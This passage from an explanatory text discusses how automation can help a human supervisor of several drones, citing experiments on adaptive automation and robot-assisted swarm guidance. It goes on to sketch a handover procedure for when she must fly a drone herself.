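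Automating another of the supervisor's tasks can also help. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested this in a simulated reconnaissance mission with air and ground vehicles, in which people also had to notice changes on a busy display. People noticed more changes and had better situation awareness when software identified targets for them. They noticed even more changes when the software stepped in only after they had begun to miss some. A returning supervisor's work is largely noticing changes, so this kind of automatic trigger could help in the first half-minute after a flight.

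Some switches to direct control are avoidable. In the experiment with a shepherding robot, people guided a swarm better with ready-made movements than by steering the helper robot. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* reports that steering required constant attention to position, route and the pressure on the swarm, and that its results varied more with how well the swarm held together. The ready-made movements worked from the outline of the whole group, which gave people something steady to act on even when the group stretched or split. The supervisor might likewise get her picture by commanding the drone to circle the warm patch at a lower height, without flying it by hand. If that did not work, she could pass the drone to a colleague, as the RISE team's arrangement allowed.

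When she does have to fly a drone herself, a handover procedure could combine several of these aids, though none of the experiments tested such a procedure as a whole. Before she took control, the drone would hover and the screen would show its heading, height, battery level and the reason for the handover. The software would stop neighbouring drones from following it. While she flew, an alert as serious as the one from the ridge would appear beside the video. When she returned to supervising, the map would replay the past minute at high speed, list what was still unanswered and mark the drones that had not yet settled. A ten-second replay would delay her by ten seconds if she had to watch it, so she should be able to skip it and go straight to the ridge.
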